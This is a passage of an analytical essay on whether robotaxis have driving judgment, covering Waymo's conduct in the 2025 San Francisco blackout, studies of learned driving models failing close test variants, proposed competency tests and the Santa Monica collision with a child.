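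### Detecting the unfamiliar

A backup is useful only if something triggers it. The car can often check the ODD by comparing its location, the rain and the visibility with fixed limits. Recognising that a scene differs from anything in the training data is much harder. Engineers can measure how far a network's internal response to a scene lies from its responses to the training examples, or run several networks and check whether their outputs differ. But a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and networks with similar training can all make the same mistake.

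Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, argue that companies do not have to train their cars on every edge case if a car can recognise an unfamiliar situation before it gets into serious trouble, make itself temporarily safe and call for help. People must then be able to get the car out of the situation. This is more achievable than perfect training, but it depends heavily on the car detecting unfamiliar situations in time.

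Suppose a car meets an unfamiliar situation once every 10,000 miles and its detector examines ten scenes per mile. The detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags one familiar scene in 1,000. Each week, a fleet driving 4 million miles would miss 20 unfamiliar situations and raise about 40,000 false alarms. Engineers can make the detector less sensitive to reduce the false alarms, but it will then miss more unfamiliar situations.

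Waymo's cars use a vision-language model, which draws on general knowledge about images and text, to help with rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning beside an otherwise clear lane, the model can prompt the car to take another route. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space, so they only supply hints to the faster software that controls the car.

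No robotaxi company appears to have published how often its cars recognise situations outside their training, so most of the evidence comes from incidents. The Waymo car that lost sight of a police officer in May 2026 moved off instead of requesting help. Cruise's software recorded a side impact while a woman lay in front of the car. In both cases the software acted on an incorrect assessment of the situation. Cars can also request help too often, as Waymo's did across San Francisco in December 2025.

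### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote assistance and waits for the answer before crossing. Remote assistance staff advise the car but do not steer or brake it.

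Waymo and the city later gave the state regulator their accounts of the day. Waymo (2026) described its operations, and the city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) drew on emergency records. Two other times come from Smart Cities Dive and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
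| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope well |
| 1:09 pm | PG&E's large outage begins. It peaks about two hours later |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
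| 5:28 pm | Emergency staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue. They are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about Grant Avenue |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

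Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of almost two per car. The Voice of San Francisco reports that some cars stopped repeatedly, though some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), give 1,593 as the number of stalled cars. Waymo says that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. Its staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved, while the city counts at least four.

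The cars also blocked seven public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents that day, compared with six the Saturday before. It considers this an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency, but it also says it can't easily separate the harm the cars caused from the harm the blackout caused.

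The driving software performed fairly well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, although the software did decide when to ask for help and where to wait.

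The blackout was a common-cause failure for the fleet. Remote assistance was the backup when a car's software had low confidence about a junction, and it worked when one car at a time needed it. During the outage, many cars requested help at once from the same group of people. Slow responses left cars stopped in the road, which added to the congestion.

Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had not paused its service earlier because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

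### How a queue strands a fleet

A remote assistance service that copes easily can fail badly after a modest rise in demand. Suppose, with invented figures, that 800 cars each reach a dark signal every five minutes while they are moving, and that remote assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars ask for help at 10% of signals, they make 16 requests a minute and rarely wait long. At 20%, they would initially make 32 requests a minute, and a queue would form. It would stop growing at about 300 stationary cars, because waiting cars make no new requests. Each would wait about 15 minutes.

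Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for roughly 3,000 cars in March 2026, according to KQED, so each would cover about 43 cars even if all of them worked at once. The assistants were in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. City supervisors questioned the use of people so far away, but Waymo said their location made no difference during the blackout. The queue example supports Waymo's claim, since moving the same number of people closer would not shorten the queue.

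Smith suspects that robotaxi companies often manage such queues badly. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could leave a whole line stuck behind one car. Answering the car at the front first, or the one blocking an ambulance, would be better. To set these priorities, the company's software has to treat the fleet as one system rather than as hundreds of separate cars.

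A bigger disaster could cut off remote assistance altogether by taking down the mobile networks, and adding staff would not help. Even when the service works, a remote assistant can give the wrong answer, as one did about a school bus. The car therefore needs a safe response both when no answer comes and when the answer conflicts with what its sensors detect.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some useful checks. If one request in 100 would have prevented a dangerous crossing, dropping 1,000 requests would allow ten dangerous crossings.

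### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually safe for a single car on a quiet street, but it may be the most dangerous thing the car can do on a railway crossing, in a fast lane or in front of a fire station. Engineers nonetheless often treat it as the safe choice when software is uncertain. Sudden braking also puts the people behind at risk, so an overcautious checker can cause crashes by making the car brake for obstacles that aren't there. At 20 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before braking, and would hit a car that had been 20 metres ahead if both braked equally hard.

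The danger of stopping also depends on how many cars do it. One car waiting two minutes at a dark junction causes a small delay, but hundreds doing so can block the streets that ambulances need, even though each car is following a rule that looks cautious.

A better design would rank the possible stopping places and consider how long the car had been waiting. A car unsure about a junction could wait before entering it, leave room for others, and move to the kerb or a side street if no answer came within, say, 30 seconds. A car already in the junction would normally clear it before stopping. Engineers would need to test these responses as carefully as ordinary driving, because the car would use them when conditions were already bad.

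### Rehearsing for disaster

Koopman considers handling one dead traffic light the bare minimum for a single robotaxi. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, he asks what happens when all the lights fail. If 98% of cars handle the failure correctly, 20 cars in a fleet of 1,000 will still be in trouble, possibly at 20 different junctions during an emergency. Human drivers also make mistakes, but they react in different ways, while cars with the same software tend to fail in the same way.

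If the 98% applied to each crossing instead of each car, and the crossings were independent, a car that crossed 20 dark junctions would have a 33% chance of getting into trouble at least once. That would be about 330 cars out of 1,000.

Koopman therefore proposes a full-scale rehearsal in San Francisco before the next major earthquake, modelled on the emergency exercises that American airports must hold every three years. In one he joined as a boy, ambulances took pupils wearing fake blood from a runway to hospital. These drills can reveal problems nobody thought to simulate, such as a wrong phone number or a hospital with no plan for 20 casualties arriving at once.

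San Francisco has similarly asked the state to require operators to write emergency plans, test them with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road, and update them as their fleets grow. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the rulemaking needed to address, and pointed to its new alerts and its round-the-clock incident team. Those changes may well prevent the same problems in another blackout, but they are weaker evidence that Waymo could handle an earthquake that also damages roads, cuts off mobile networks and sends thousands of people out of the city.

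A useful drill would involve turning off the traffic signals in one district, cutting the data link to some of the cars and blocking several streets. Observers would time how long it takes to clear a route for a fire engine. They would also call the hotline. From July 2026, a California law requires it to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds. The city should choose the time of the drill and keep it secret, because the company could bring in extra staff if it knew.

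## Why passing a driving test does not show judgment

Hyundai put a self-driving Ioniq 5 through a simulated licence test in Nevada and gave it a mock licence when it passed, according to the motoring journalist Goreham. This was a publicity exercise, but some people seriously argue that a driving test good enough for a 16-year-old is good enough for a car. Koopman rejected that idea in a 2016 blog post and returned to it in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric* (2020).

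### The licence argument

To get a licence, a person usually has to reach a minimum age and pass a test of the traffic rules, an eyesight check and a short road test. Koopman argues from the age requirement that society must want something from drivers that the tests do not measure. A 12-year-old who drives brilliantly and knows every rule still cannot get an American licence, or even a permit to practise on public roads with an adult in the car. Koopman calls the missing quality maturity, and the applicant's birth certificate serves as the evidence for it. Even if an automated car passes the tests, its developer still has to show that it has whatever quality the age limit stands for, and Koopman says it is unclear how anyone could do that.

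The measured part of a driving test reveals less about a car than about a person. An eyesight check mostly shows whether someone needs glasses, because a person who can read the letters will also recognise a ladder lying in the road. A car may have excellent cameras and still not recognise the ladder. The road test covers parking and signalling but not skids, burst tyres or failed brakes. Another car ran a red light during Koopman's test, but only by chance.

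By the zero-event bound, a ten-mile drive without a serious mistake rules out only rates above about one mistake every three miles, whether the driver is a teenager or a robotaxi. The examiner's confidence in the teenager therefore comes almost entirely from what everyone already knows about people.

Krisher (2024) reported in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* that some researchers would rather design a new test for machines. Koopman argues against using the human test.

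### What maturity has to supply

Koopman expects a mature driver to do six things. Engineers can turn some of them into rules more easily than others.

Declining to drive when impaired is probably the easiest part of driving judgment to automate. A person should stay off the road when drunk, exhausted or without working wipers. A robotaxi's impairments might include mud on a camera or a lidar misaligned by a parking bump. Engineers can list the checks and program the car not to start a trip if it fails one. The car will miss faults that nobody built a check for, whereas a person who hears a new grinding noise may pull over without knowing what it is.

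A mature driver can also bring the car to a safe state when something has gone wrong. If a tyre bursts on a bridge with no shoulder, a rule can make the car slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A rule for whether to stop there or drive slowly for 300 metres to the far side is harder to write, because the right choice depends on the damage and the traffic behind. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman in 2023 was following a rule meant to get it to a safe place.

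Drivers also need to allow for other people's mistakes. The safe-gap formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety partly does this by leaving room for the car in front to brake hard. But if that car is weaving as though its driver were drunk, a sensible driver drops much further back than the formula requires. Engineers could add a rule about weaving, but they would need another for a mattress working loose from a roof rack.

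Avoiding danger early means acting before a hazard appears. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* gives two examples, a Waymo car that hit a child who came out from behind a tall SUV, and a Zoox robotaxi that hit the opening door of a parked car in January 2026. Both companies described the danger as sudden. A rule can make the car slow down beside tall vehicles and keep a door's width from parked ones, but it is harder to specify every ordinary scene that calls for extra care, such as an ice-cream van across the road from a playground.

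Noticing that something is wrong is even harder to reduce to rules. Calcalist gives the example of standing water that could hide a washed-out road. A depth limit is easy to write, but the car may be unable to measure the depth, let alone detect a missing road surface. A person might notice that the kerb has vanished or that the cars ahead are turning round. Engineers could program each clue they thought of, but the list has no obvious end.

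Driving also requires improvising. Koopman imagines a truck broken down on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. It is illegal to cross the line, but the truck may be there for hours, and people routinely drive round it. Part of the decision is arithmetic. If the car needs to travel 35 metres in the oncoming lane at 5 metres per second, that takes seven seconds, during which an oncoming car at 20 metres per second covers 140 metres. The car therefore needs at least 175 metres of clear road ahead. But the car also has to judge whether the truck has really broken down, because it could be waiting at a railway crossing, for a worker with a stop sign, or because a power line has fallen in front of it.

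In all six cases, engineers can write down a good response to a situation once the car has recognised it. They struggle to specify how the car should recognise a situation that nobody described in advance, or how it should decide which rule gives way when two conflict.

### Why a short test works for people

People can misunderstand something in countless ways, but they make a fairly small number of predictable mistakes. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why exams work. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question exposes the mistake.

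They call a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept can answer all of them correctly. In symbols, let *F* be the set of ways in which people interpret a concept, *f*\* the correct interpretation and *S* the questions. Then *S* is a keystone set if, for every *f* in *F*,

*f* = *f*\* on *S* implies *f* = *f*\* everywhere

and no smaller set of questions would do. The guarantee covers only interpretations in *F*. If a machine can misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, it may answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong about the rest.

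Learner drivers have similar bodies, childhood experiences and a great deal of common sense. Long before they drive, they have learned that a person hidden by a bus still exists and that children chase things. The road test can be short because it only has to check the driving skills they have added to this knowledge. London's black-cab exam shows how much the meaning of a test result can depend on who takes the test. Candidates memorise 25,000 streets, and one who recently passed had been trying for five years, according to CBS News' *Robotaxis coming to London pose a threat to traditional cabbies*. Passing shows that a person is persistent and has got to know the city, but a computer could name the same streets using only a stored map.

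Some invented numbers show what happens to a test when a new kind of candidate takes it.

| | Chance of passing | Per 100 people | Per 100 machine designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 90% | 80 | 40 |
| Handles the test items but fails on close variants | 90% | 0 | 40 |
| Unprepared | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Number who pass | | 76 | 76 |
| Share of passes that are competent | | 95% | 47% |

Brittle designs pass at the same rate as competent ones, so the pass rate does not reveal the problem. Stricter marking would not help either, because both do equally well on everything the examiner tests.

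Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven language models could apply concepts they had defined. The models defined concepts correctly 94% of the time, but after a correct definition they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. Those models are now old, and current ones may well do better. The argument does not depend on the exact rate, but its relevance to driving depends on how learned driving systems fail.

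### Learned drivers on close variants

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models in the CARLA simulator on 100 short routes with familiar situations. It also tested them on a variant of each route, with the same place and traffic but one thing changed. On average, the models' success rate was 22.8% lower on the variants than on the originals.

A driving model can fail a test after a change that would hardly matter to a person. PlanT 2.0 scored perfectly on a set of simulated roadworks, but its score fell to zero when researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. The simulator gave it the exact position of every object, so a sensing error could not explain the failure. It had apparently learned to go round cones rather than obstacles in general. Another model, TransFuser++, detected a vehicle blocking the whole road and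 still planned to drive on at full speed.

The models do generalise, but not where a person would expect. They did much better when the right response was to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar. The four best lost only about 7% of their score in these cases, and most still stopped at stop signs partly covered by snow or stickers.

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) changed one measurement at a time, for example moving two parked cars closer together until they closed the road. An updated version of TransFuser stopped all 12 times when the gap was too narrow. An examiner who watched a person do this would assume that the person would also wait for a gap before turning left across traffic. The model waited in only 6 of the 29 cases where it should have, and hand-written software waited in only 13. The model also failed to pass a vending machine or a plastic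 chair at the roadside in four of six attempts, despite having about eight metres of free road, yet it drove past a trampoline every time.

A badly chosen score can hide such failures. SimLingo, another model, pushed through the blocked gap in all 12 runs but still got the highest average driving score on them, because the scoring rewards progress along the route as well as penalising collisions.

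The experiments tested research models in a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over directly to real roads. Waymo's cars could hardly have such a good injury record if they drove like this. The experiments show that a learned driver can pass a test item and fail a close variant of it, but they do not measure how often a commercial robotaxi does so. No robotaxi company appears to have published a test that pairs items with close variants.

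### Giving the right answer and driving the wrong way

The knowledge test has a similar weakness. Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path, so an examiner could ask one what it would do at a closed road. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on rare situations such as accidents and road closures. Depending on the model, at least one action in the written reasoning differed from the planned path in 50% to 97% of scenarios.

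Eight of the ten models planned better when the researchers converted their written answers directly into paths. The driving-specific reasoning models also mostly handled rare scenes better than older systems that do not write out their reasoning. So some of these models may have useful knowledge about unusual situations that does not affect how they steer.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found that one model, Alpamayo-1.5, ended up on the side it had named in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than a coin toss. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but deleting its reasoning changed its path more than rewriting the reasoning to recommend something else did. A model's driving may therefore match its stated reasoning without being caused by it.

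The written part of the licence test depends on human learners usually doing what they say, though they don't always. A learner who explains why you should wait behind a school bus will normally wait behind one.

### Are 16-year-olds a good standard?

Age is a crude measure of maturity. American teenagers crash more than four times as often per mile as drivers aged 20 and over, and their fatal crash rate is about three times as high, according to IIHS's *Teenagers*. But *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* cites evidence that experience matters more than age, and that crash risk falls steeply in the first months whatever age people start. Most early crashes come from poor skills, inexperience and inattention rather than recklessness, according to research cited in *Simulator Pre-Screening of Underprepared Drivers Prior to Licensing On-Road Examination*.

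The evidence on experience weakens the idea that a 16th birthday brings good judgment. Koopman accepts that age is an imperfect guide to judgment and says only that the licensing system works well enough for society to keep it. States also limit the damage through graduated licensing, which requires supervised practice and restricts what new drivers may do. The evidence suggests that the licence rests partly on maturity and partly on the expectation that a new driver will learn quickly from a modest amount of driving. A developer can't assume that a car will learn this way, and so has to show that updates improve the car and that it is safe enough in the meantime.

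Machines have an advantage over teenage drivers because they don't drink, text or get tired. Yoshida recalls that Cruise ran a newspaper advertisement in 2023 with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". Koopman agrees that avoiding drunk, distracted and tired driving could make roads safer, but that doesn't mean the car can handle the unexpected. Suppose impairment and distraction cause 40 of every 100 human crashes. A machine that avoids all 40 but adds 50 through mistakes no person would make has 110. If it adds only ten, it has 70 and is much safer than people. We can't tell which case applies just from knowing that the machine is never impaired or distracted.

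A fleet can also pool its experience. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, told CBS News that the company's software learns from every ride and is "the most experienced driver in the world". An average person drives about 700,000 miles in a lifetime, so Waymo's 271 million driverless miles amount to nearly 390 lifetimes of driving. Pooling is an advantage because new teenage drivers make the same mistakes every year, while a company can correct a mistake once and send the correction to every car.

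Still, 390 lifetimes of driving don't include what people learn outside a car. A person may recognize the danger of a flooded road without having encountered one before, because they know about water from baths, rivers and the news. Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles before the company found that they might enter standing water on faster roads. Maturity matters most in situations that don't recur, where pooled experience is less help.

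### If the results are good, does judgment matter?

One could reply that if a car rarely hurts anyone, nobody needs to know whether it has judgment. The Scientific American essay compares driving software to medicines, which American regulators approve based on their results even when nobody fully understands how they work. It favors certifying any car that does at least as well as people in the same scenarios.

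On streets where Waymo has enough results, it would be odd to dismiss a large fall in injuries because the car cannot improvise like a person. But a licence permits people to drive before they have a record, and in places they have never seen. A teenager who passes the test in a dry suburb is allowed to drive through a snowy city the next day. Results from Phoenix are much weaker evidence of how a robotaxi would cope with snow, where we would want to know about its judgment.

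The comparison with medicine is also incomplete, because a doctor can stop a treatment when a patient reacts unexpectedly, but a robotaxi has no driver to take over.

Results also depend on what people count. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) points out that crash statistics leave out cars blocking ambulances and passing school buses. Yoshida and Koopman argue that society wants careful and competent drivers, and British police guidance lists unnecessary braking and misusing lanes to get ahead of others as careless driving. Someone who runs red lights on empty streets every night may never hit anyone, but few people would call them a good driver. Defining good results broadly enough to include all this would again require an examiner to assess how the car behaves in unusual situations, which is most of what people mean by judgment.

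### Engineering rigour in place of age

Koopman suggests treating a good engineering process as the machine's equivalent of being 16. He challenges anyone who relies on a driving test to explain what in the vehicle, the design team or the project provides the missing maturity. He points out that aircraft makers design planes carefully and use tests to check that the design process worked, rather than just flying the planes to see whether they crash. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told a congressional subcommittee that following the industry's own standards was the only viable way to achieve safety.

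There is much less data to support using engineering rigour as a proxy for judgment than there is for age. States have licensed millions of people and recorded their crashes, so they can see how risk changes with age and adjust the rules. Only a few companies have run driverless fleets, and nobody has comparable figures linking their engineering processes to how their cars handle unfamiliar situations. People also tend to gain judgment as they grow up, while following a safety standard leaves a car with fewer unexamined hazards, which is valuable but not the same as judgment.

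A lift carries the public without an attendant, and people trust it because engineers designed it rigorously, but it has no judgment. It doesn't need any, because the shaft keeps out nearly everything the engineers did not plan for. Much of a robotaxi's safety works the same way. When engineers require the car to slow down beside parked vans, they are using their own judgment in advance. The operational design domain keeps the car away from conditions they could not plan for, and remote assistants provide human judgment when the car gets stuck.

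Rigorous engineering is mainly a substitute for judgment in the car. It can also be weak evidence that the car has judgment, since a careful team is more likely to have removed the cones from a roadworks test and found out what its car does. But the results of that test are much better evidence than the team's good habits, because a rigorous process could just as well produce an accurate report that the car's judgment is poor.

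Rules can substitute for a driver's judgment only as far as engineers foresee the situations a vehicle will meet, and far more can happen on a street than in a lift shaft. Even a simple rule like staying still after an impact needs an exception for railway crossings, and engineers have to think of that exception in advance.

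## Attempts to measure judgment

Several groups have tried to measure how well a car decides what to do. Their methods range from staged tests that count collisions to legal standards that describe a careful driver. Measures that are easier to score generally capture less of the car's judgment.

### A driving test for machines

Henry Liu leads the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles. In October 2024 he proposed a national driving test that such vehicles would have to pass before using public roads. According to Krisher, he wanted the test to check basic skills such as turning left without a green arrow, stopping at a stop sign and yielding to a small pedestrian. Liu said any company ready for large-scale deployment should find the test easy, and accepted that no test could prevent every crash.

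Such a test could keep bad cars off the road even if passing it did not show that a car was good. The industry is also asking for such tests at the federal level, according to RealClearPolicy's *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). They would cover behavioural competencies, meaning the ability to handle situations that a car will regularly meet, such as another car cutting in. AVSC, an industry safety consortium, calls an assessment of these competencies a "directional indication" of safety and a starting point for further work.

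Liu's group has since published a detailed method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The method assesses whether a car whose parts all work responds safely to other traffic and avoids creating new dangers. Outside assessors can run the tests without knowing how the software works. A Behavioral Competency Test stages one familiar situation at a time, and a Driving Intelligence Test puts the car in simulated town traffic to estimate how often it crashes.

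To test how a car handles a cut-in, the assessors vary the gap and the difference in speed when the other car starts to move across. They take realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins and grade each combination by how hard the tested car must brake to avoid a crash. A high-risk case requires harder braking than about 99% of the recorded drivers used. The assessors leave out cases that need almost no response and cases in which nobody could avoid the crash. The car drives each remaining case three times and fails the competency if it collides even once.

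*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system passed 6 of 14 competencies in simulation. The table gives some of the results.

| Situation | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
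| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian crosses elsewhere | 33 | 79% | Fail |
| Another car turns left across its path | 99 | 56% | Fail |
| Another car merges into a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| It turns left without a green arrow | 91 | 3% | Fail |

The software hit nobody in 150 runs at a crosswalk, but it hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs away from crosswalks. An examiner who watched only the crosswalk runs would have badly misjudged how the software responds to pedestrians.

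Software can also pass a test while driving poorly. Liu and colleagues grade each run on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. When a car in the next lane drifted into the automated vehicle's path, the software avoided every collision and passed, but they rated its initial response as aggressive in 51% of runs.

Liu and colleagues aim for 95% confidence in a pass, but this assumes that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. In their cut-in example, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. That is risky for learned software, since one model could get past roadworks only while the cones were there. Without this assumption, passing 36 cases drawn at random would rule out only failure rates above 8%.

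### Staying out of trouble

The Driving Intelligence Test comes closer to measuring judgment, because a car can do well by staying out of danger, for example by not lingering in another driver's blind spot. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, among drivers who sometimes overlooked another vehicle. Importance sampling made it possible to estimate from so few laps that Autoware crashes about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

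Some crashes came from a lack of foresight. On a roundabout, the software kept going because it had the right of way, and responded only once another car was in its path, even if that car had shown no sign of stopping. It also halted in the middle of a junction because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. On a small roundabout, it froze after planning a new path around another car, a fault that appeared only when the two cars were in particular positions. The researchers had not scripted any of these situations, and Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout fault after hearing about it.

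The estimated crash rate is less certain than the individual faults. Liu and colleagues gave the software the exact position of every object, so they did not test its perception. Their simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. But the method adjusts the drivers' error rates until the simulated crashes match real statistics, so the match is weak evidence that the simulated drivers make mistakes realistically.

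Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla with Full Self-Driving on a real track. The car passed all ten cases, five with a dummy car turning left across its path and five with a child dummy crossing the road outside a crosswalk. They meant this only as a demonstration, and five passes out of five in each scenario are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

Nobody has yet shown that these scores predict safety on real roads. Waymo's software would be a good subject for a study of this, because its crash rates in several cities are already public. If the test reproduced those rates without further adjustment, that would be strong evidence that the simulated traffic is realistic, though not strong evidence of how the car would behave in situations the simulator leaves out.

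### The American plan

NHTSA intends to write competency tests into federal rules. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency would identify the competencies and create tests for them, and aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends. He says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA will keep using recalls and enforcement for individual incidents.

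The next step is an advance notice, in which NHTSA asks for comments before it drafts a rule. The agency had planned to publish the notice in October 2026. It was still working on it in early September, according to Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*, which describes the notice as a possible step toward a formal certification framework. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a round-up from 19 November, lists new proposals on tyres and lamps and an early December workshop on regulating automated driving, but no competency notice. NHTSA therefore appears to be some way from choosing the tests, let alone the pass marks.

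### A competent driver in numbers

Engineers can ask whether a good human driver would have avoided the same crash, instead of setting a pass mark for each situation. A reference driver model describes mathematically how such a driver responds to a conflict. Engineers put the model and the automated car through the same simulated conflict and compare the results.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the person at the wheel may look away. These systems must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Op den Camp and de Gelder point out that somebody then has to establish which collisions those are. For a car that cuts in at a steady speed, the regulation requires the system to avoid a crash whenever

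TTC > *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35

TTC is the time to collision in seconds, and *v* is how much faster the automated car is going than the other car, in metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² uses up *v*² / (2 × 6) metres of the gap before the speeds match. Dividing that distance by *v* gives the first term, and the 0.35 seconds allows for the system's response. If the automated car is 5 m/s faster, the limit is 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 metres. Engineers measure the gap once the other car is about 30 centimetres over the lane line, and the requirement applies only if that car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

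An annex to the regulation also describes a competent and careful human driver. This driver notices a cut-in when the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways, more than cars normally wander within a lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²).

With the same 5 m/s difference in speed, the model driver loses 8.8 metres of the gap, 5.8 before braking and 3 while braking. If the gap was 10 metres when the other car began to move across, the model driver avoids the crash, so the automated car should too. With a gap of only 6 metres, the model driver crashes, and engineers can class the collision as unpreventable.

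The result depends on the chosen values. Shortening the 0.75-second delay by a quarter of a second would make cut-ins up to 1.25 metres closer preventable. The result also depends on when the comparison starts. The model driver does not account for the next lane ending, but a person who had seen that it was about to end might have dropped back several seconds earlier and widened the gap from 6 metres to 20.

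Waymo uses a more elaborate model called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The model driver's reaction time depends on how quickly the scene departs from what the driver expected, rather than being fixed. The driver responds later to a car ahead slowing gently, where evidence of a problem builds up gradually, than to someone running into the road, where it is clear almost immediately. In 2022, Waymo published simulations of fatal crashes in which the model driver and Waymo's software each replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the software avoided 75%.

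The NIEON model (non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict) is a tougher benchmark than the average driver, since nobody is attentive all the time. But it describes only what a driver does once a conflict has begun, not how a careful driver would have approached the place where it began.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, released preliminary findings in March. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school at about 8:30 am and turned left onto 24th Street with nobody aboard.

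In early accounts, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB found from video that she had got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at the junction and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front. According to Land Line's summary of the findings, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph, braked, and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

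Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected a pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model.

The difference comes from when each starts braking. If the car and the model driver both brake at 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres and slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres. The car therefore began braking roughly 2.3 metres before the model driver would have, or 0.3 seconds sooner at 17 mph. This probably spared the girl worse injuries.

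Suppose the model driver had been going at 10 mph when she appeared, at the same distance from her and with the same reaction time. Stopping from 10 mph takes 1.4 metres. The driver would still have had the 1.3 metres, plus the distance saved by travelling more slowly while reacting. Even with a reaction time of a twentieth of a second, that saving would have covered the remaining 0.1 metres.

| Driver | Speed when she appears | Speed at impact |
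|---|---|---|
| Waymo's model of an attentive human | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| The model driver, approaching more slowly | 10 mph | Stops before reaching her |

So slowing down beforehand would have helped more than reacting 0.3 seconds faster. Waymo's comparison cannot show whether a careful driver would have slowed down, because it estimates what a human would have done in the same situation, starting at the same speed.

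There were good reasons to slow down. When it opened its investigation, NHTSA (2026) noted that it was drop-off time and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. EVMagz reports that the agency wants to know whether the car drove with appropriate caution in those conditions. A parent who had just dropped a child off there would have known that more children were likely to get out of waiting cars.

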